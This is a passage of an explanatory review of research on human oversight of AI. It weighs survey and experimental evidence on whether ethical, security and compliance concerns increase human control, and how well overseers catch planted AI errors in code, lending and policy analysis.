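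Human-in-the-loop design predicted trust in this study, with a path coefficient of 0.52, compared with 0.64 for explanations and 0.34 for ethical governance. The human-in-the-loop scale covered oversight and social cues in negotiations, so some of the 0.52 may reflect the value of dealing with a person rather than the power to override the AI.

The path coefficient for human-in-the-loop design, 0.52, also calls for caution because it appears to equal the design's correlation with trust in the validity table. The three predictors appear to correlate 0.42 to 0.49 with each other, and when predictors overlap this much, path coefficients are usually smaller than correlations. A regression on these three predictors alone would give about 0.23 for human-in-the-loop design. The published model also included AI use and several control variables, which could account for some of the difference.

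Another result shows how much estimates depend on which relationships researchers include in a model. In the first model, AI use had a coefficient of −0.41 on trust. Using the same answers from the same 238 people, Mejri and Skhiri then added a curved relationship between AI use and trust, and let AI use affect trust through explanations and human-in-the-loop design. The direct coefficient became 0.02, and the combined indirect effect was 0.31.

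The second model treats human-in-the-loop design as an outcome of AI use. The study's most relevant figure for the argument that ethical, security and compliance concerns drive human control is an apparent correlation of 0.42 between ethical governance and human-in-the-loop design. Mejri and Skhiri treat the two as separate influences on trust, although a researcher who accepted the argument could model governance as an influence on oversight.

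#### Personnel management

Patnaik and colleagues surveyed 290 employees in India whose organisations used AI for tasks such as recruitment, scheduling or performance reviews. The study again treated human-in-the-loop presence as a predictor. Employees who reported more human involvement also reported somewhat more trust in AI (coefficient 0.261) and less technostress (−0.243), the strain of coping with demanding technology.

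Most of these respondents were probably describing oversight by someone else. An employee may know that a manager signed a performance review without knowing whether the manager questioned the AI's rating. The measure therefore reflects how visible human involvement is more than how much control it provides.

The printed figures are also hard to reconcile. Human-in-the-loop presence is the only predictor of technostress in the reported model, so with a coefficient of −0.243 it would explain about 6% of the variation, but the paper gives 28.7%. The calculation may have included other variables, because the paper also reports a statistic of 1.69 for overlap between predictors on this path, and that statistic is always 1 when there is only one predictor.

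#### Medicine

*Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions* (Gu and Zhang, 2026) starts from concerns, as the driver argument does, but does not measure oversight. Gu and Zhang analysed 697 questionnaires from respondents in China, recruited mainly online and through referrals on the messaging app WeChat.

The study divided ethical concern into six dimensions: privacy, accountability, fairness, safety, transparency and the loss of human care. All six predicted higher overall perceived risk. The largest coefficient (0.238) was for worries that AI would replace doctors or weaken their relationship with patients. Higher perceived risk predicted lower trust (−0.240), and higher trust predicted greater willingness to accept medical AI (0.395).

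These concerns were therefore associated with less willingness to use AI. This differs from wanting someone to supervise it, because if a patient refuses an AI diagnosis, there is none for a doctor to oversee.

The concern scale would also be poorly suited to testing the driver argument. Worrying that AI will replace doctors is close to wanting doctors to stay in control, so the two would correlate almost by definition. Gu and Zhang also included the item "I support establishing more comprehensive AI medical laws", which makes support for regulation part of the measure of ethical concern.

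### Studies closer to the driver argument

Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, measured how much human involvement people want. In March 2025, 923 Swiss adults moved a slider between "100% human" and "100% AI" for each of 17 tasks. They also rated how objective each task was and how risky errors would be. On average they wanted 41% AI involvement in judging creditworthiness, 33% in medical diagnosis and 22% in court judgments.

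The outcome in this study is how much human involvement people preferred. Across the 17 tasks, people preferred less AI for tasks they perceived as riskier (standardised coefficient −0.7). The published table gives the unstandardised coefficient as −0.07, which lies outside its confidence interval of −1.09 to −0.22. Recalculating it from the published task averages gives about −0.66. By that estimate, people preferred about 7 points less AI for a task they rated 10 points riskier than another, if the two were equally objective.

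Without that last condition, the correlation between risk and preferred AI involvement is only about −0.30, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 17 tasks. People saw little risk in composing a song or writing a novel but still wanted humans to do most of the work. The regression compares tasks rather than people, so it cannot show whether people who worry more about AI want more human control.

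Michel and Siegrist compared people's levels of trust and found a result that complicates the argument that compliance concerns drive human control. People who had more trust in AI providers and regulators also had more trust in AI, which in turn was linked to a preference for more AI involvement. Confidence in regulation may therefore reduce the demand for human control. However, the participants were consumers, not compliance managers, and a bank may add reviewers to satisfy a regulator even if its customers would accept fewer.

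*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) surveyed product managers about which responsible AI practices they had adopted and used conditions at their workplaces to predict adoption, controlling for firm size and industry. The practices covered fairness, security and safety, privacy, transparency and accountability. The results are odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that a practice is more likely when a condition is present. For example, if half of managers adopt a practice without the condition, an odds ratio of 2 means that two-thirds adopt it with the condition.

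This design treats organisational practice as the outcome, as required by the argument that concerns drive human control. But a practice can promote fairness or privacy without anyone reviewing AI outputs. The same managers also reported both the conditions and the practices.

In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, 26 of 33 health workers in Kenya rated human oversight of AI recommendations as very or extremely important. Seventeen chose over-dependence on the technology as their main concern, and only four chose data privacy and security. The paper reports the concerns and ratings separately, so it does not show whether more worried workers valued oversight more. A sample of 33 is also too small to detect any but a fairly strong correlation.

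Questionnaire studies often use people's concerns about AI to predict whether they will use it. In *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions*, Al-Shahrani, Alharbi and Alqurashi (2026) surveyed 119 health professionals and students and found that those who perceived more risk were less likely to intend to adopt AI (coefficient −0.185). In *A Double-Edged Algorithm Attitude*, students who perceived more ethical risk were more averse to algorithms, with a much larger coefficient of 0.592. Aversion might lead a student to check AI output more carefully or to avoid AI altogether, and only checking would count as oversight.

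| Study | Respondents | Role of human oversight | What the study predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mejri and Skhiri | 238 professionals, EU and Southeast Asia | Predictor | Trust in a purchasing system |
| Patnaik and colleagues | 290 employees, India | Predictor | Trust and technostress |
| Pyae | 153 chatbot users | Predictor | Satisfaction and feeling of control |
| Gu and Zhang | 697 people, China | Absent | Perceived risk, trust and acceptance |
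| Al-Shahrani and colleagues | 119 health professionals and students, Saudi Arabia | Absent | Intention to adopt AI |
| *A Double-Edged Algorithm Attitude* | Students | Absent | Aversion to algorithms |
| Michel and Siegrist | 923 adults, Switzerland | Outcome, as a preference | Preferred split between humans and AI |
| *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* | Product managers | Outcome, only indirectly | Adoption of responsible AI practices |
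| *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support* | 33 health workers, Kenya | Rating of its importance | Nothing |

None of these studies measures ethical concern, security concern and compliance pressure separately and uses them to predict how much control people actually exercise. The coefficient of 0.52 from the procurement study doesn't support the argument that these concerns drive oversight, because it describes a possible effect of oversight rather than a cause.

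### Objections and the defenders' replies

Even if a study treats human control as the outcome, as in the worked example, critics could raise several objections. Defenders of the driver argument have a reply to each.

#### Timing and direction

Researchers cannot tell from a one-time questionnaire whether concerns or human control changed first. Defenders of these studies can reply that theory and common sense are enough to establish the direction of cause, at least for compliance, since one bank's decision to hire reviewers did not cause the EU to pass the AI Act.

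This reply is good for the law itself but weaker for what managers report. A questionnaire measures the pressure a manager perceives, and a bank with many reviewers may hold more training sessions and audits that remind its managers of the rules. For ethical concern, causation is plausible in both directions. Mejri and Skhiri acknowledge a similar problem in their own study, since organisations that care about trust may invest more in explanations.

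#### One respondent for both sides

When the same manager rates concern and control, their mood, optimism and wish to look responsible affect both answers. Researchers try to limit this bias by promising anonymity and varying the answer scales, and they test for it afterwards. Patnaik and colleagues used Harman's single-factor test, which checks whether one factor explains more than half of the variation in all the answers. In their data, a single factor explained 27.3%, so they concluded that bias was not a serious threat.

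The test is easy to pass. In the worked example, if each construct had four items with an average correlation of 0.50, the largest factor would explain about 44% of the variation. The study would pass even though a shared tendency of 0.20 had raised the combined explained variance from 22% to 35%. Pyae is more cautious, warning that the satisfaction model probably overstates the variance explained because all the measures came from the same people.

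#### "Ethical and security" in one construct

Researchers may combine ethical and security concerns because respondents who report one tend to report the other. Gu and Zhang, for example, found support for a single broad ethical concern behind their six dimensions, one of which was safety and reliability.

Combining ethical and security concerns into one score can hide which concern matters. Suppose the two correlate 0.50 with each other. If each correlates 0.40 with human control, their average correlates 0.46 with it. If ethical concern correlates 0.60 with control and security concern only 0.20, the average also correlates 0.46. In the second case, the path coefficients would be 0.67 for ethical concern and −0.13 for security concern. At the same level of ethical concern, banks with more security concern would report slightly less human control, perhaps because they automate their responses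 to attacks. With only the combined score, security concern would appear to increase control.

A large sample does not make a scale a better measure of concern. *Empirical Examination of AI-Powered Decision Support Systems* (Żywiołek, 2024) uses 11,315 responses from owners and managers of Polish companies, selected by judgment, not at random. Its information security scale had two items, on the physical security and the IT security of equipment. Both describe protective measures, which a company might have because it is worried or because they came with its computers. With so many responses, even a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant, whatever the scale measured.

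#### Intended and actual control

In their answers, managers may describe the bank's policy, what they would like to happen or what reviewers do. Defenders of these studies can argue that managers know the procedures well and that random mistakes would make a relationship look weaker than it is. Pyae makes the same point about measurement noise.

The reply works if mistakes in reporting control are unrelated to concern. Suppose concern correlates 0.50 with reported control, and reported control correlates 0.60 with actual control in the banks' logs. On that assumption, the correlation between concern and actual control would be 0.50 ÷ 0.60, or 0.83. But a manager who worries about ethics may also exaggerate how much the bank does about it. Without an assumption about the mistakes, the correlation between concern and actual control could be anywhere from −0.39 to 0.99. With concern and reported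 control still correlated at 0.50, reported and actual control would have to correlate above about 0.87 to guarantee that more concerned banks tended to exercise more control.

People's judgments of their own performance are a poor substitute for a comparison with records. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) asked 342 AI users in South Korea whether their trust matched the performance of the system they had chosen. Users who trusted the system more also tended to say that their trust was well judged (a coefficient of 0.631). Rehman stresses that this measures perceived calibration, which may differ from actual calibration. Someone who trusts a bad system too much could also say that their trust is well judged.

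#### Sector, size and competition

A common cause could produce all the correlations even if neither concern nor compliance pressure affected control. Bank size could be such a cause, because large banks have more compliance staff, more reason to fear bad publicity and more loan officers. In the worked example, a single cause that correlated 0.74 with concern, 0.81 with compliance pressure and 0.68 with control would reproduce all three correlations.

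Defenders can fairly say that few single causes are that strong, and that researchers can control for obvious candidates. If firm size correlated 0.40 with each construct, controlling for it would lower the coefficients only from 0.27 to 0.22 and from 0.39 to 0.35. Mejri and Skhiri controlled for firm size, digital maturity, negotiation frequency and region.

Other causes, such as competition, are harder to measure. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, links competition to faster deployment and weaker authority for ethical oversight, even at organisations with strong public commitments to ethics. Firms facing less competition may therefore have time for both ethical discussion and human review. Competition could also weaken the correlation between concern and control by reducing actual control while reported concern stays high.

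Personality is another possible common cause. In Gu and Zhang's study, a general tendency to trust had a coefficient of 0.555 on trust in medical AI, more than twice the size of the coefficient for perceived risk. A manager who distrusts new technology might report more concern about AI and insist on more human review.

### Designs that would answer the objections

Measuring concerns and human control from different sources would remove much of the bias that comes from relying on a single respondent. At each bank, a compliance officer could report compliance pressure, a risk manager could rate ethical and security concerns on separate scales, and the credit system's logs could show how many scores loan officers reviewed and changed. A manager's wish to look responsible would then no longer affect the measure of control. Researchers would still need cases where the score was known to be wrong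 to tell whether the changes were right.

Measuring the same banks repeatedly would help establish the direction of the relationship. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) provides some evidence that this is practical, as it studied people's oversight work in their everyday jobs over three months.

A bank study could measure concern and control in January and again in July. Suppose that in January they correlate 0.50, that January control correlates 0.70 with July control, and that January concern correlates 0.45 with July control. Holding January control constant, the coefficient from January concern to July control is (0.45 − 0.70 × 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50²), or 0.13. Most of the 0.45 would therefore arise because banks with more control in January still had more in July. Researchers would run the same calculation from January control to July concern and compare the two coefficients.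 A change between the surveys, such as a new chief executive, could still have affected both concern and control.

Regulation could provide a stronger test because it puts pressure on some firms for reasons that have little to do with their managers' attitudes. Mejri and Skhiri suggest an instrumental variable, a source of variation that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. It would combine an industry's exposure to the AI Act's high-risk categories with signs of compliance intensity, such as audit requirements. They propose it for studying whether explanations increase trust, but a similar measure could help test whether compliance pressure increases human control.

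Comparing industries is difficult because high-risk ones differ in other ways. Banks and hospitals, for instance, employed people to review important decisions long before the AI Act. Researchers would avoid this problem by staying within one industry and comparing credit models the Act covers with those it doesn't, before and after its duties begin. They could add questionnaires and check whether compliance pressure and the share of scores that officers review rise together only for the covered models.

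## Experiments on what makes people want or exercise more control

In an experiment, a researcher changes one possible cause of human control and sees whether control changes with it. Suppose they send 400 bank managers a description of a credit model and ask what share of its scores a person should review. Half the managers, chosen at random, also read a warning that the model may discriminate by ethnicity. Because the choice is random, the two groups will be similar on average in bank size, trust in technology and tendency to agree with statements. If the managers who read the warning ask for review of 60% of scores and the others ask for 45%, the warning probably caused the difference. The managers' answers can't have affected who read the warning, because that was decided at random.

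This result would show only that the warning makes managers want more control. To find out whether people also exercise more control, and do so well, the researcher would have to give loan officers real files, count how many they open, and plant wrong scores to measure hit rates and false override rates. An effect on one outcome may not carry over to the others, since a worried manager may order reviews of every score and officers may then skip those reviews.

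### Task complexity and the demand for review

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, embedded an experiment on managers in a quarterly business survey that ZEW, a German economic research institute, posts to chief executives. The sample was 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, about 12% of those contacted. Most of the replies arrived between June and August 2026.

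Every manager imagined needing extra long-term capacity for work that entry-level staff typically do. At 730 firms, the questionnaire described standardised, clearly structured tasks, such as maintaining data. At the other 705, it described tasks that require professional judgement, contextual knowledge and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations. Managers then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring someone and how important it would be for a person to critically review the AI's results.

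A total of 1,359 managers gave a valid rating of the importance of review, and the main analysis used the 1,205 who also answered all the background questions. The average rating was 4.32 for standardised tasks. Complexity raised it by about 0.15 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.04 to 0.25), which is equivalent to about one manager in seven moving up by one point. The scale left little room for a larger effect because its maximum of 5 was only 0.68 above the average for standardised tasks.

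Complexity had a stronger effect on whether managers wanted to use AI at all. It lowered their willingness to use AI instead of hiring by 0.54 points, from an average of 3.21. Before adjusting for background differences, the effects were about 0.16 standard deviations for review and 0.39 for using AI. A bank might likewise respond to a difficult type of loan by hiring another officer to assess applications without AI. People would then have more control over lending, but a study that counted only reviews of AI outputs would not record this increase.

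The experiment varied task complexity, not ethics, security or law. Rost and Stephany expected complex tasks to increase demand for review because errors might be harder to detect and have worse consequences, but the design cannot separate these two reasons. The managers answered about a hypothetical situation, so the experiment does not show how many results people at their firms would actually review.

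Managers at firms that used more kinds of AI also rated review as slightly more important, by 0.064 points for each additional kind. The experiment randomly assigned only the two task descriptions, so it can't show what causes this link. Using AI may teach managers the value of review, or managers who already insist on review may feel safer adopting AI.

### Moral content and willingness to delegate

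*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of how people react when a machine makes decisions with serious moral consequences. In most of them, participants read about either a human or a machine decision-maker and rated how acceptable it was for it to make the decision, from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Rating for a human | Rating for a machine |
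|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| A missile strike on a terrorist, with a good or bad outcome | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Risky surgery on a child, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| The same surgery, with the decision-maker's past success rate given | 2.94 | 2.49 |

Participants preferred a human even when the decision turned out well, so they were not simply reacting to a machine's failure. But most did not want to exclude machines. When 100 people chose who should decide about the surgery, 96 wanted a doctor to make the final decision, 64 of them with advice from the machine and 32 without it. The other 4 chose the machine.

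Performance affected this preference when participants chose between a doctor and a machine. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the machine. When the machine's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. But when participants rated only one decision-maker, raising its success rate from 75% to 95% had no detectable effect. Similarly, a model's high accuracy may not persuade a bank manager who can't compare it with the loan officers' accuracy.

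The aversion is better established than its cause. Participants who thought the machine less able to think and feel generally found its decisions less acceptable. To test whether this perception explains the aversion, Bigman and Gray gave the machine an expressive voice and had it describe itself as capable of emotion. Participants' ratings of its ability to feel rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but the acceptability of its decisions barely changed (2.29 and 2.43). The researchers suggest that an emotional machine may have unsettled people, cancelling out any benefit.

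These studies also don't establish that a decision's moral nature causes the aversion to machines, because they varied who made the decision but every decision was a moral one. People might dislike a machine choosing a company's suppliers just as much, and Bigman and Gray acknowledge that the aversion may extend to many kinds of decision. They repeated the missile experiment without telling participants what kind of mind the machine or the officer had, and again found a preference for the human (2.77 to 1.65). Direct replications by other researchers appear to be scarce.

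A master's thesis by Samland, *Quando os Decisores Delegam Decisões Estratégicas à IA?*, varied the moral content of the decision instead. The 146 participants in the analysis imagined being senior decision-makers at a multinational company. Some decided whether to enter a new market, which had only financial consequences, and others decided whether to close a factory, which would put local people out of work. The thesis also varied the AI's stated accuracy (80% or 99%). Everyone was told they would be accountable whether or not they delegated the decision to the AI.

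Participants were less willing to delegate a decision about closing a factory than one about entering a market. The effect stopped being statistically significant once the model allowed it to differ between the two levels of accuracy. This is weaker evidence against the effect than it seems, because the ethics coefficient in such a model usually measures the effect at only one accuracy level and so relies on about half the participants. A bigger problem is that the two decisions differ in more than their ethics. A cleaner test would use the same factory closure in both conditions and vary only whether the workers would lose their jobs or move to another site.

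Moral content can also make people prefer AI. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between making a moral decision and upholding a rule that others have already agreed, such as a ban on suppliers that use forced labour. Across five studies, consumers rated AIs that upheld such rules more favourably than people who did, because they were less likely to suspect the AIs of ulterior motives.

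If managers think as these consumers do, an ethical concern could reduce human control. For example, a bank might automate a human check because it worries that its staff might ignore money laundering by a profitable customer. Anyone making the driver argument would therefore need to specify the concern, since distrust of the model and distrust of the staff could have opposite effects.

### Accountability and checking

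Experiments on accountability usually measure what people do with automated advice. *Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA, describes two errors that over-reliance can cause. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, such as when a loan officer overlooks a forged payslip because the fraud software raised no alert. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it, such as when a loan officer refuses a sound application because of a wrong red signal.

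An experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000 is the standard reference on whether accountability reduces these errors. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer such errors than students who did not.

By contrast, when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some professional pilots accountable for how they flew a set of simulated flights, it had no significant effect on performance. However, the pilots' behaviour varied with whether they said they felt accountable. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise found that students and pilots who felt accountable verified the automation more and made fewer errors.

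The experimenters did not randomly assign how accountable pilots felt, so conscientious pilots may have both felt more accountable and checked more. Pilots are also accountable for their flying every day, which may explain why an experimenter's instructions added little. If so, a new accountability rule might increase checking more for a temporary clerk than for an experienced loan officer who already signs every decision.

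Accountability may also matter more when the automation is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were accountable. This fits the idea that accountable people check more, but the groups were small and the result needs repeating.

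#### What the overseer has to answer for

An overseer can be accountable for missing errors, reversing good decisions, or both. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy describe a worry among ethicists that officials will follow an algorithm too readily because they fear punishment for departing from it.

Signal detection theory can show how large this effect might be. Suppose the earlier loan officer, who has a sensitivity of 2.0, reviews 1,000 scores, 50 of them wrong, and picks the threshold that minimises their own expected penalties.

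| How the bank penalises the officer | Hit rate | False override rate | Overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally for both mistakes | 32% | 0.7% | 22 | 40 |
| Five times more for a missed error | 63% | 4.8% | 77 | 64 |
| Five times more for a false override | 10% | 0.05% | 6 | 45 |

Penalising missed errors more heavily makes the officer override the model over three times as often, but leaves more errors than the model would make alone. That may be worthwhile if missed errors do far more harm than other errors.

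The table assumes that accountability changes only the officer's caution, but their sensitivity might also rise if they read the files more carefully. An experiment can separate the two effects only if it includes both right and wrong advice.

Financial incentives have effects similar to those of accountability. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) put people under financial pressure while they worked with an AI adviser. With more at stake, they used the advice more appropriately and discounted wrong advice more often, though a revised version of the paper reports that pressure can also make reliance less appropriate. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 participants, found that a new incentive scheme significantly reduced over-reliance, which is following the AI when one's own judgement would have been better.

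An employer can change incentives of this kind more easily than a software supplier can. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that the organisation using a system controls many of the motivational and organisational causes of automation bias. For example, a bank that pays officers per file closed could undo the effect of the supplier's on-screen warning.

### How decision aids affect felt responsibility

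If feeling accountable leads people to check more, weakening that feeling could lead them to check less. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a decision aid can weaken it. In the experiment, 274 people watched videos from a simulated delivery drone, which ran into ten critical situations. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the others as unsafe. In the last situation, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

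Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in the other three groups. They also felt that they knew less and had done less to cause the crash. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, so two actions were enough to prevent these effects.

Before the final crash, the aid never removed the right action, so participants with one option made the most accurate decisions. Reducing the choice from six actions to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy. The restriction to one option was also the only one that made participants feel less responsible.

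Participants with one available action could reject it, but they did so in only 22 of 700 decisions (about 3%). Faas and colleagues regard rejection as a pseudo-choice, like the pseudo-options that Sterz and colleagues describe, because rejecting the action could not resolve the situation.

The abstract reports that the restrictions did not affect how responsible participants held the AI, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six available actions. Judgments of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

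The experiment measured responsibility only after the last crash, so it does not show whether people who feel less responsible later check less. The pilots who felt accountable checked more, but that study did not randomly assign the feeling. A direct test would restrict some overseers' choices for a while, then give everyone the same full set of options and see who checks the advice.

### Security risks and legal duties

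None of these experiments varied the risk of a data leak, an attack or a loss of control over the system, so they do not test whether security concerns lead to more human oversight. People might respond to such a risk by adding reviewers, but they might also restrict the system's access to data or automate the defence, since an attack can move faster than a person can read an alert.

Experiments that vary a legal duty also appear to be rare. Making participants accountable to an experimenter is a poor substitute, because a law mainly affects the organisation, which then decides what to ask of its staff. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) analyses penalties and effective oversight with a formal model, so its results follow from its assumptions and don't show how a bank's managers would react to a fine. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered trial due to run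 until December 2027, varies people's accountability for an AI tool's errors when they forecast product demand. It will add evidence on individual accountability, not legal duties.

One experiment could test whether ethical, security and compliance concerns each make people want more human oversight. Bank managers would read about the same credit model, with or without each of three additions: evidence of discrimination, a recent data leak and a legal duty to review its scores. Including or omitting each addition at random gives eight versions, so the researcher could estimate the effect of each addition separately. This is hard to do with questionnaires because the three concerns tend to occur together. Managers could then divide a fixed budget between human review and other uses, which would be more informative than asking them to rate the importance of review.

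If the effects were as small as the one on the importance of review in the German firms, about 0.16 standard deviations, the experiment would need about 1,200 managers to have an 80% chance of detecting each. The same managers could test all three additions, because half of them would read each one. To test whether greater demand led to better oversight, the researcher would then have loan officers work on files with planted errors, under the review budgets that the managers had chosen.

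## Experiments on whether overseers catch errors

Researchers usually test whether overseers catch errors by planting faulty outputs among sound ones. They can then compare the share of these faulty outputs that an overseer caught with the overseer's own account of the work and a log of the overseer's actions.

Overseers in these experiments miss many errors, often while feeling confident in their work. They also reject a lot of sound advice from the AI, so telling them to trust AI less would not solve the problem.

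### Silent errors in AI-written code

The programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives the most detailed account of how checking fails. It began with interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. Some said they checked less once the system had done well for a while, and some realised this only when something went wrong. One started checking properly again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

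The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short tasks each, such as totalling the charges on a member's account. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, test it or ask the agent about it. Each person met three situations, twice each:

- The code was correct.
- The code failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the fault.
- The code passed the checks but contained a silent defect, which participants could find only by reading closely, thinking through the requirements or running a test of their own.

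All participants had to pass the automatic checks before finishing a task, but the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, then completed the other three.

In the billing task, for example, the code should have subtracted refunds from a member's total but ignored them. Someone who reran the supplied example might miss the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total would not be zero.

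Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, a hit rate of 39%. The rate varied widely between defects. Nine of the 12 people who encountered the billing fault fixed it, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. A hit rate therefore depends as much on the errors chosen as on the overseer. A bank that tested its officers on planted errors could get a high or low hit rate from the same officers by choosing different errors.

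The logs and the participants' messages to the agent show how far people got with the 43 defects they missed.

| Where the checking stopped | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Participant relied on the required automatic check | 6 |
| Participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Participant tested for a plausible but unrelated fault | 5 |
| Participant's test exposed the defect, but they misread the result | 5 |
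| Participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 cases, people did more than the task required. Participants made at least one extra check in 92% of the silent-defect tasks, but most of these checks could not have revealed the defect. An auditor who only counted extra checks might therefore have concluded that oversight was nearly universal. Some participants asked the agent whether its own code was right, which left the judgement to the agent as well as the work. One participant who succeeded noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tested a mixture, and saw the code fail.

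A loan officer could make the same mistake by recalculating an applicant's income from the payslips without checking whether the payslips were genuine, and the review would still look careful in the bank's log.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If lending is similar, a bank choosing overseers should put knowledge of loans ahead of knowledge of the software.

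Besides the 39%, the break-even rule from signal detection theory requires knowing how often participants damaged correct code. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report this, so their results do not show whether the review reduced errors overall.

### Why confidence failed as a measure

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. These ratings were a poor indicator of whether it did. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when participants had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Only 8% of participants caught the timetable defect, yet average confidence on that task was 4.08.

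This is probably because the question was about the code, and people who missed a defect had seen nothing wrong with it. The code looked plausible and had passed the checks. A participant who never thought about refunds had the same reason to be confident as one whose code handled refunds correctly. Only people who suspected a fault they had not found would have reported low confidence, and there were few of them.

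Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked, and they had much better evidence for this rating because it concerned their own conduct. Their ratings averaged 4.14 on silent-defect tasks where they caught the fault and 3.49 where they missed it.

The most useful comparison is within the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. Comparing each person's two ratings removes differences in how people use the scale. Suppose one loan officer rates their checking 5 on Monday and 4 on Tuesday, while another gives 3 and 2. Both probably checked less on Tuesday. But comparing the first officer's Tuesday rating of 4 with the second's Monday rating of 3 would rank the first officer's worse day above the second's better one.

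These ratings are still a weak measure of thoroughness. Within the same person, self-rated thoroughness correlated only 0.26 with time spent and 0.16 with the number of times they ran the code by hand. Participants also gave the ratings after the task, so those who had found a defect may have rated themselves as thorough for that reason. Time spent has a similar problem. People spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect, but some of the extra time must have gone on fixing it.

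More elaborate measures did no better. Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes, and those who fixed a defect shifted their gaze less often than those who missed it. But the 16 people who had one success and one failure shifted their gaze more often when they succeeded. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish successes from failures. An employer who used eye tracking to identify inattentive reviewers could easily pick out the wrong people.

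### Experts who adopt the AI's view as their own

Many decisions have more than one reasonable answer, so researchers cannot calculate a hit rate for them. For example, a bank analyst estimating the effect of a new lending policy may have two defensible choices of past loans to use. Researchers can still test whether the person or the AI is deciding by randomly assigning which option the AI favours.

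In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect from data each analyse a data set with an AI agent and recommend whether to extend or end a policy. A coin toss decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour on four analytical decisions and on the final recommendation. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. Participants did not know about the coin toss.

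Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions. A coin toss determined that option, so it would have matched their choice half the time if they had used only their own judgement. The result is consistent with people following the agent in 72% of decisions and ignoring it in the other 28%, half of which would have matched by chance.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant, but the earlier choices had already shaped much of the outcome. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A manager who reviewed only the analyst's conclusion would have missed the earlier decisions, where the agent had more influence.

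Participants correctly recalled most of what they had decided, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Asking these analysts how much the AI had influenced them would therefore have revealed very little about its actual influence.

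Either option was reasonable here, so following the agent was not a mistake. Someone with no strong view might sensibly accept a good argument. But this is a problem when an organisation relies on the expert as an independent check. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) used Claude Code, the company's own product, as the agent, so the result may differ for other agents or for people who distrust Anthropic's agent.

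Experts can be unaware of other influences too. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. The agents, who averaged seven to nine years of experience, relied on the false prices as heavily as the students did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement.

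AI advice can also discourage people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports a study in which access to AI advice cut accuracy from 27% to 9% and the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. If these are percentages of all answers, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%. "I don't know" is often the right answer for an overseer, such as a loan officer, because it leads them to escalate the case to someone else.

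### Whether overseers prevent discrimination

Discrimination is harder to plant in an experiment than a programming fault, because it is usually a pattern across many decisions. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house scientific service, studied it with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals, who were as willing to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

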